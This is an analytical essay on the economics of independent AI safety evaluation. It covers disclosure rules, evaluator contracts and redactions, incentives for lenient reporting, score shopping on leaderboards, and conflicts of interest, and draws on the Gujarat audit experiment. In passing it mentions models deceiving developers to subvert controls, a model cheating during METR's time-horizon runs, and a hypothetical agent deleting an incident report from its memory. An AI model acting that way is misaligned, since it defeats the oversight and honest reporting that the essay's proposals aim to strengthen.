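- Publishing costs nothing beyond the effect of the news itself. A report on a jailbreak may help attackers, which gives even a careful developer a reason to stay silent.
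- Customers draw the right conclusion from silence. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), people who received no report were not suspicious enough, and guessed that the hidden number was better than it usually was.

What customers should infer from a developer's silence depends heavily on whether they know it commissioned a test. If they know that the developer in the worked example did, they can infer that the model failed, and they should put the chance of a flaw at 47%. If they think there is only an even chance that it did, silence should raise their estimate from 10% to about 15%.

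METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how a contract can remove this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. All four stayed, but if one had left, readers would not have known that it had joined and so could not have held its absence against it.

### How a duty can reduce testing

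Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) studied markets in which customers can't see whether a seller has tested its product. Without a disclosure duty, sceptical customers assume that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a failure. In the worked example, they would treat an untested model as if it had a 47% chance of a flaw. If the test is free, the developer therefore has the model tested and publishes the result if it passes.

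If the law requires developers to disclose every result and they obey, silence means that the developer ran no test, so customers put the chance of a flaw at 10%. Testing would give the developer an 83% chance of lowering their estimate to about 2% and a 17% chance of raising it to 47%, for an average of 10%. If customers' spending falls in proportion to the risk they perceive, the developer can expect the same revenue whether or not it tests, so it no longer has to test to avoid suspicion.

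Shavell (1994) considered sellers that can use information to make a product more valuable, as well as to persuade customers. He found that when disclosure is voluntary, sellers tend to gather too much information, partly because customers are suspicious of sellers that disclose nothing. When disclosure is mandatory, sellers still gather information that is worth its cost, because customers pay more for the improved product. This is reassuring for faults that affect paying customers, but less so for flaws that would mostly harm other people, since nobody pays the developer more for protecting them.

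Polinsky and Shavell (2012) applied the same reasoning to dangerous products. A duty to disclose helps consumers use what companies already know, but companies learn more when they can keep unfavourable findings to themselves, so either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. If companies must pay for all the harm they cause, the choice of rule makes no difference, because fully compensated customers don't mind the risk and companies gain nothing by hiding it. AI developers are unlikely to pay for all the harm they cause, because a catastrophe could be too large for them to cover and some harms are hard to trace to a model.

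The theory therefore supports a duty to disclose most strongly for tests that developers would run anyway or are legally required to run. For other tests, the case for the duty depends on how many of them it would discourage, and no one has measured this for AI.

### Liability, audit duties and narrower tests

When disclosing a flag costs $100 million and the test costs $2 million, testing leaves the developer $4 million worse off. A court could reverse this by awarding extra damages against a developer that released a flawed model without testing it. Because the model has a 10% chance of being flawed, extra damages above $40 million would make the test worth buying. If the developer instead had to compensate everyone for all the harm, the test would be worth $35 million to it before disclosure costs, and it would refuse a free test only if disclosing a flag cost more than about $206 million.

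An audit duty can have the same effect. If releasing a model without an outside report carried a $10 million penalty, the developer would rather lose $4 million than pay it. It would then buy the $2 million test as long as disclosing a flag cost less than about $135 million.

But the developer can still choose how much to test. Suppose a test with half the scope costs $1 million, catches half as many flaws and raises half as many false alarms. The decision value and the expected cost of disclosure both fall by half, so the developer loses $2 million instead of $4 million. A document review that never flags anything would cost it only the $200,000 fee. Whenever the full test is a net loss to the developer, each cut in scope makes it cheaper to comply with the audit duty. A disclosure duty therefore increases the need for rules on minimum scope.

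Apollo said in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. OpenAI has trade secrets to protect, so it may not have been trying to avoid bad news, but readers of an inconclusive report can't tell which motive led to the limits.

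One remedy is to make the developer register each planned test with a regulator before anyone knows the result. The regulator would then notice if the developer didn't report a result. This would work less well for open-ended investigations, because their most useful questions often emerge partway through.

### What current laws make developers report

| Law or code | What the developer reports | To whom | When |
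|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | A model report, including available reports from outside evaluators | AI Office | Normally by release |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
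| California SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The public | At or before release |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
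| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |

California also gives developers 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It requires only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to summarise risk assessments.

None of these rules requires a developer to publish every adverse result. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments that a developer carries out under its own published safety framework, so the developer influences which results it must summarise. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage developers from leaving the worst finding out of a summary. Under the EU Code, developers pass on outside evaluators' reports only as far as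 confidentiality obligations allow.

California requires developers to publish their summaries when they release a model. The developer in the worked example holds a flagged model back, so it would have nothing to publish about that model, and the test would keep its full $15 million value. The confident developer, which puts the chance of a flaw at 2%, would ordinarily release a flagged model and expect to earn $44 million. If releasing the model also meant publishing the flag, at a cost of $100 million, it would hold the model back. That is better for the public, but it makes the test a $5 million loss, so the developer would avoid the test unless another law required it.

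The incident-reporting rules discourage testing less. In the EU, a serious incident must lead to actual harm, so a bad test score doesn't qualify. California's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour, so a developer can test for deception without creating a reportable incident.

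California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If a software agent inspected an incident report and then deleted it from its memory, and a court attributed the agent's knowledge to the company, the deadline could pass before any employee knew about the incident. A contract that exempts dangerous findings from deletion should therefore also exempt reports of actual incidents.

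### What evaluators may publish

The evaluator's contract therefore determines what the public learns about most adverse results. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives Anthropic's terms for the METR team working inside the company. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI, and Transluce has published its own terms.

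| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports | Transluce has editorial control |
| What the developer may redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
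| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo's protection against redacting unfavourable findings is useful but limited. Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert their controls. OpenAI couldn't remove that conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the confidential training records that support it. Readers would then have to trust Apollo's judgement, and if OpenAI disputed the conclusion, no outsider could check who was right.

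Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but also gives it control over evidence that may exist only in its employees' memories. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

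Grossman and Milgrom's argument gives readers reason to treat a refusal to attest as evidence, though not proof, that a statement is unfavourable. Suppose a tenth of the statements Apollo wants to use are unfavourable. OpenAI refuses to attest to any of these, and it refuses a fifth of the others for legal or commercial reasons. A refusal would then raise the chance that a statement is unfavourable from 10% to 36%.

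Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Meta-transparency gives readers some of the knowledge that argument depends on, because they learn that information exists even when they can't see it.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and to that committee. A serious flaw in an internal model could therefore be reported to people with the power to act on it but not to the public.

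Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

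### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. It said the November redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the risk METR was studying. Withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders who can't see the evidence can't judge how much of it had to stay secret.

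OpenAI's critics object mainly to the limits on what evaluators can find out. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

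Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about what they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they fall short of Altman's promise.

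The critics are right that these limits weaken the right to publish, because evaluators can't report a problem they had no chance to find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned before the pilot that such work might achieve little without the necessary access. Still, a spontaneous remark to an outsider could expose a trade secret or a colleague's private life, so some control over conversations is reasonable. A rule that let evaluators speak to anyone but required approval before publication would protect most of the same secrets while hindering the investigation less.

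Anthropic's terms are more generous but voluntary. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A right to publish findings is worth less if the developer can respond by withdrawing future access.

### Publishing conclusions without the evidence

A published conclusion can still influence a regulator or customer, but readers can't apply their own standards to it. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 10% chance that a model has a flaw but reports only that the risk is "acceptable". In the worked example, release is profitable for the developer if the chance of a flaw is up to 25%, but it is a net loss to society if the chance is above about 4%. The report would therefore reassure the public as well as the developer, even though only the developer has good reason to be reassured by a 10% chance.

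Anthropic's account of its research speed-up shows how much can depend on wording. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one leading indicator in the private report that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

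In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders need the evidence to judge which finding should worry them more, particularly because METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

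Withholding evidence also slows the science. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies can't develop common safety standards unless they know what their competitors do in enough detail to try it themselves. She adds that scientists outside the industry need the evidence because they have less to gain from faster development and may balance speed and safety differently. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to developers. She accepts that complete openness is impossible and says that METR withheld its prompts and code when it reported on the OpenAI incident.

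Redactions can be less damaging than this. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in 2025, the company had removed relatively little and marked each gap in the public text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found the redactions justified on balance after considering their scope, Anthropic's reasons, the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also described some of the missing evidence, disclosing for example that it had shared an estimate of the increase in effective compute used for Claude Opus 4. Readers could then see what kind of evidence METR had relied on, although METR still couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to its assurance checklist.

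Evaluators can leave claims out of a report without marking a redaction. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledged that it had omitted some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers who can't see the omitted claims or the evidence behind them can't tell whether it was being careful or too lenient.

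## Bias when the developer chooses and pays its evaluator

METR wanted to stay on good terms with the companies in its Frontier Risk Report, and this affected some of its judgement calls even though none of the companies was paying it. An evaluator that also depends on the developer for income has a further reason to hold back criticism. That reason exists even if the developer never asks for a favourable report or threatens anyone, as long as it is free to hire someone else next time.

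Developers can usually choose the evaluators they pay. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This is overstated, since government institutes also test models, but it is true of most paid work.

### When leniency pays

An evaluator that has found a problem can report it plainly or soften it. Softening it pays when

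*dF* > *qR*

where *F* is the future profit the evaluator expects from this client, *d* is how much an adverse report raises the chance of losing the client, *q* is the chance that the leniency comes to light, and *R* is the profit the evaluator would then lose elsewhere.

Suppose an evaluator expects $10 million in future profit from a developer and thinks an adverse report would raise the chance of losing that profit by 30 percentage points. Softening the report is then worth an expected $3 million to the evaluator. If exposure would cost it $50 million in other business, softening the report is profitable on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 6%.

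The chance of exposure may well be that low. In the worked example, a flagged model has a 47% chance of being flawed, so more than half the time a softened report leads to no accident. If there is an accident, the evaluator is exposed only if someone traces it to the evaluation. If the chance of that is 10%, the overall chance of exposure is 4.7%, and the evaluator gains from leniency. An evaluator with only $15 million of other business at stake would gain from leniency unless the chance of tracing the accident was above 42%.

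Most evaluators care about more than money, and many took up the work because they worry about AI. But they can soften a report without consciously lying, by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on a series of close calls.

Economists studied a similar problem in credit ratings after 2008, when many top-rated mortgage securities collapsed. The issuers had chosen and paid the agencies that rated them. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro model an agency that learns privately whether an investment is good or bad and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives and others take ratings at face value. An agency that inflates a rating earns its fee now, but loses future profits if the investment fails and investors realise the agency lied.

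The agency inflates the rating when the fee is larger than this expected loss. Trusting investors make inflation more likely, because they pay more for a highly rated investment, so the issuer will pay more for the rating. Inflation is also more likely in a boom, when more investors are trusting and fewer investments fail. Competition between agencies can make things worse, since an issuer with two agencies to choose from can publish only the more flattering rating.

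Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found evidence that competition lowered the quality of credit ratings. As Fitch took market share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, those two agencies' ratings rose and predicted defaults less accurately.

AI evaluation shares several of these conditions. The industry is booming, few customers can judge a safety report, and the accidents that matter most are rare. Bolton and colleagues suggest that issuers pay rating agencies up front and that agencies publish every rating, so that an agency doesn't lose money by giving a bad rating and the issuer can't hide it. An AI evaluator on a fixed fee already gets paid whatever it concludes. But the developer can hire someone else to evaluate its next model, so the evaluator may still be lenient to keep the work.

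### Shopping among honest evaluators

Published results can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp assume that each rating agency makes an unbiased estimate with some error. The issuer collects several ratings and publishes the best one, and investors don't fully account for this. When an investment is simple, the agencies mostly agree, so the issuer gains little from collecting another rating. When it is complex, their estimates vary more, and the best one is likely to be too high. Adding more agencies gives the issuer more chances to get a rating that is too high.

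The test in the worked example catches 80% of flaws and flags 10% of sound models. Suppose the developer commissions that test from three evaluators whose errors are independent, and publishes one passing result if it gets any.

| | One evaluator | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flawed model gets a pass | 20% | 49% |
| Chance that a sound model gets a pass | 90% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a flaw, given a published pass | 2.4% | 5.1% |

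Releasing the model is a net loss to society if the chance of a flaw is above about 4%. A pass from a single evaluator therefore justifies release, but the best of three results does not, even though the two published reports could be identical. Readers who knew about the other two tests could correct for them.

Evaluators can get different results for the same AI model depending on their methods. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. METR published every version of the estimate, but a developer could choose its result if it could choose the method, or choose among evaluators who preferred different methods.

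A developer may want the highest score it can get on a programming test and the lowest on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon. Shopping among evaluators for these results would make the model look more capable to customers and less dangerous to regulators.

There seems to be no public case of a developer collecting several safety evaluations and hiding the bad ones. Confidential contracts would make such a case hard to discover, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that this does not happen.

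### Publishing the best of many scores

There is good evidence that developers have shopped for scores on a commercial leaderboard by varying the model instead of the evaluator. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking members of the public to vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations from *The Leaderboard Illusion* in which testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

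Publishing only the best score inflates results even if the tested variants are equally good. If a model's true score is 100 and a test gives 90 or 110 with equal probability, a company that tests once and publishes the result will average 100. If it tests two identical copies and publishes the better score, it gets 110 three times out of four and averages 105. With five copies, it averages 109.4.

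With more realistic errors, which follow a bell curve around the true score μ with standard deviation σ, Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best of *N* scores as

μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

This formula overestimates the gain when *N* is small. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it gives a gain of 49 points from 20 attempts, but the exact figure is about 37. The exact gain is 11 points for two attempts, 31 for ten and 40 for 27, so most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts.

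Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the leaderboard under different names, and their scores differed by 17 points.

Some of the gain from testing many variants can be real, because a company learns which version people prefer. If half of the variation between scores came from real differences in quality, about 25 points of a 50-point gain would be real and the rest would be luck. Testing the chosen version again with fresh votes would remove the luck. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper and said it wasn't unfair to other companies if one chose to submit more versions.

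The version a developer submits can also affect its ranking more than luck does. The Llama 4 model that Meta advertised near the top of the leaderboard was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower when the leaderboard's operators added it.

This shows that selective publication distorted some public scores, but not that the evaluator scored any company leniently. The public cast the votes, and the scores were biased because companies could keep results private. To guard against this, a safety evaluator could publish each result with the number of versions it tested for the developer.

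### Simulating a paid leaderboard

Dave and colleagues also simulated what might happen if such a leaderboard became a business that sold its services to the companies it ranked. Their model has six AI companies, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, several kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers. Each simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds. The companies, the regulator and the investors follow fixed rules in some runs, and in others a language model makes their decisions.

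In the paid version of the market, companies pay a fee from their research budgets for each extra submission and publish their best score. Paying companies also get early information about how new tests weight different abilities. Some have a parent company that gives them extra money for submissions. The researchers compared this market with one that had none of these features.

| Change when the evaluator becomes a business | 30 rule-based runs | 2 language-model runs |
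|---|---|---|
| Market concentration (0 to 1, where 1 is a monopoly) | +0.041 | −0.029 |
| Likely reading | Larger companies gain | Larger companies lose a little |

Neither effect is established. A difference as large as the rule-based one would arise by chance about one time in five. Both language-model runs showed a fall, but two runs would agree on the direction half the time even if the change had no effect.

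In the two language-model runs, the gap between published scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly. One company, Apex, gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its budget by about two points. Dave and colleagues attribute Apex's gain to being well placed to use the extra submissions, not to a better product.

The wider gap is weak evidence, because the researchers built the best-of-many effect into the simulation and made it as strong as possible by removing the usual delay in reporting scores. The simulation also has only one evaluator, whose reputation never changes, so it can't test whether a rival would undercut an honest evaluator or whether customers would stop trusting a lenient one. Bolton and colleagues' predictions depend on the answers to both questions.

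### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

A developer can also gain an advantage by funding a test before anyone runs it. Epoch AI announced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper the same day.

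Most people learned of the funding in January 2025, when a contributor complained online that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them.

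Later that month, Epoch gave more detail on the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch would hold back for testing.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. This doesn't prove cheating, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, the two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But an outsider couldn't rule out that access to the problems had helped, even without direct training, for example by showing OpenAI which kinds of mathematics to work on.

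The established problem is that a sponsor had privileged access and readers of the first results didn't know. Dave and colleagues point out that sponsorship differs from an ordinary submission fee, which every company can pay on the same terms. A sponsor may learn what scores well on a benchmark before its competitors do.

### AEF-1 and the letter on embedded evaluators

Evaluators have since written rules to make such arrangements visible. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum's founding members included METR, SecureBio and RAND. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The European AI Office has endorsed the standard's main provisions, according to Dave and colleagues.

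The AEF-1 checklist covers access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators with a conflict of interest should step aside. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator financially or organisationally. The evaluator also has to disclose potential conflicts, such as shares in the developer or its competitors, or staff who work for either during the evaluation. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report.

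The Forum followed this with an open letter in September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 200 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several heads of evaluation organisations. They set five conditions for evaluators working inside developers:

- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its pay must not depend on what it finds.
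- **Variety.** Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to report directly to the developer's board and publish their findings and evidence, after time-limited redactions for specified reasons.
- **Protection from retaliation.** This covers lawsuits, and evaluators should also be confident that their funding will continue after an unflattering report.
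- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the developer's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The fourth condition comes closest to addressing the problem of renewal. A developer could comply with a ban on result-dependent pay by paying a fixed fee and still not rehire the evaluator the next year. The signatories were therefore right to ask for secure funding as well, though they didn't specify how to provide it.

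The first condition would exclude some current arrangements. Accenture's heavy use of Claude Code, for example, looks like significant other business with Anthropic.

Neither document is law. As California relies more on evaluators, it has to resolve conflicts of interest, among other problems, according to CalMatters. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has called on governments and AI companies to create standards committees, partly to help evaluators do their jobs properly.

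### Donors, former colleagues and future access

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that refusing developers' money doesn't make an evaluator independent. He traces links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation that funds AI safety work.

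Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell were being inspected and a charity with similar ties paid for the inspections. He thinks many reasonable outsiders who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less, which is METR's own test for a conflict of interest.

The comparison shows why the public might be suspicious, but not which way the donors' money would push a result. A donor with shares in an AI company gains if its models look safe, while one who gives out of fear of AI might prefer alarming findings, and the same person can have both motives. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and says the structure matters more than any individual's intentions.

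*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) describes gaps in AEF-1. The checklist includes a question about whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, but none specifically about a job that ended the month before, past consulting or a pending job offer. The scientific journal PNAS treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant.

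Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company.
- A researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.
- A former consultant to OpenAI co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

The first conflict is the most serious, because someone who hopes to join a company has a direct reason to please it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team on that assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. One person on a team that small could have had a noticeable influence. But Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own report, where METR disclosed the conflict even though the checklist question didn't require it.

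AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's stake would more naturally encourage harshness than leniency. The Forum's letter partly addresses this for embedded evaluators because it rules out ownership or governance by any frontier AI company, but it doesn't specify whether a minority investment counts as ownership.

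He also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access as leverage over current evaluations. This is probably his most important point, since it applies even to an evaluator with no conflicts of interest from its staff, donors or fees. Disclosure can make readers aware of this dependence but can't remove it.

### How far the replies answer the criticism

Few people know how to investigate a frontier model, and many of them learned at an AI company or with a grant from an AI safety charity. A rule that excluded everyone with recent ties would leave too few people to do the work. Evaluators could still require them to disclose those ties, as PNAS does when it asks authors to declare recent interests, without reducing the number of qualified people. If an evaluator's employee is discussing a job with the developer, moving that person to another project would usually be enough.

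Evaluators can also point to policies that go beyond AEF-1. METR, for example, refuses payment from developers and donations from developers' employees. Mowshowitz criticised the limits on OpenAI's embedded assessments but still described the four assessors as credible partners. A good reputation is some evidence of past honesty, but a lenient evaluator would also rely on its reputation to be believed, at the risk of losing it.

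The best counterargument to concerns about bias is that evaluators have reached conclusions the developers would not have liked, as METR did about Anthropic's early warning threshold and Apollo Research did about the early version of Claude Opus 4. These cases show that evaluators don't always stay silent in return for access. They don't show how often evaluators soften their findings, because one that toned down a third of them would still publish plenty of criticism.

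The clearest evidence of influence on safety evaluations is METR's admission about its Frontier Risk Report. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer's payment changed a safety evaluation's conclusion. The leaderboard and FrontierMath cases show selective publication and undisclosed access, but the argument that fees cause leniency still rests on theory and evidence from other industries.

The public record is also too small to settle the question. In the worked example, honest evaluators would flag 17% of models. If evaluators that depended on developers flagged only 10%, they would be suppressing about two flags in five. A researcher would need about 370 evaluations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by conventional statistical standards. The map of evaluation funding described earlier found only about 166 outside evaluations of any kind in 75 system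 cards.

Even a larger sample could mislead, because developers with safer models may choose different evaluators from developers with something to hide. To separate the effect of payment from the effect of that choice, someone other than the developer must assign the evaluators, preferably at random, as researchers did with factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

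## Other payers and other ways of assigning evaluators

Since 1996 the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to undergo a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who measures its emissions in three seasons and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays the auditor in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

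### The Gujarat experiment

The old system worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, though proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they hadn't taken. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that only 41% did.

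The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system that ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
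- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

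Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The average drop also depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

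There were too few plants to test each change separately, so every plant in the new system got all of them. The experiment therefore can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. Neither a higher fee nor repeat checking does much if the plant can still choose an auditor known for leniency.

When pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise when it started, so another change at the same time could explain part of the rise.

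### What could carry over to AI

Random assignment is harder with fewer evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while perhaps only a handful of organisations can test an AI model for a given risk. Even a draw among three would stop a developer from rewarding leniency with the next contract. But if the developer could exclude one of the three before the draw, it could always exclude the strictest, which would raise the most lenient evaluator's chance of selection from one in three to one in two. So an independent body should rule on any objection about security or conflicts of interest.

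The developer would also have to give the chosen evaluator access. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure and losing its water and electricity, yet about three in ten submitted none in a given year. Few AI developers face a comparable penalty, so random assignment would need either a legal duty to be audited or a binding promise from developers to give access to any evaluator chosen at random.

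Fixed fees carry over easily if the fund sets them for an agreed scope, but repeat checks cost more. Repeating one in five of the $2 million tests in the worked example would add an average of $400,000 to the cost of each test, and the developer would have to keep the exact model version available. Automated tests are the easiest to repeat. In an open-ended investigation, two honest teams may find different flaws, so paying them for agreement would discourage unusual findings. Planting known flaws and checking whether the teams find them would measure accuracy better.

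The colleges that did the repeat checks were not allowed to audit these plants for a fee, so they had no clients to please. A government institute could repeat checks on AI systems in the same way. It would still need to watch for developers gaming the tests, because better incentives for auditors don't prevent that. Gujarat's auditors scheduled their visits in advance under both systems, which gave plants time to turn on their pollution controls.

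Rotation is simpler than random assignment but probably much weaker. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes moving assessors to a different developer after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, but the audit reports were still unreliable. An auditor that has to leave one client needs another, and a reputation for leniency helps it find one. With only about five leading AI developers, that reputation would spread quickly.

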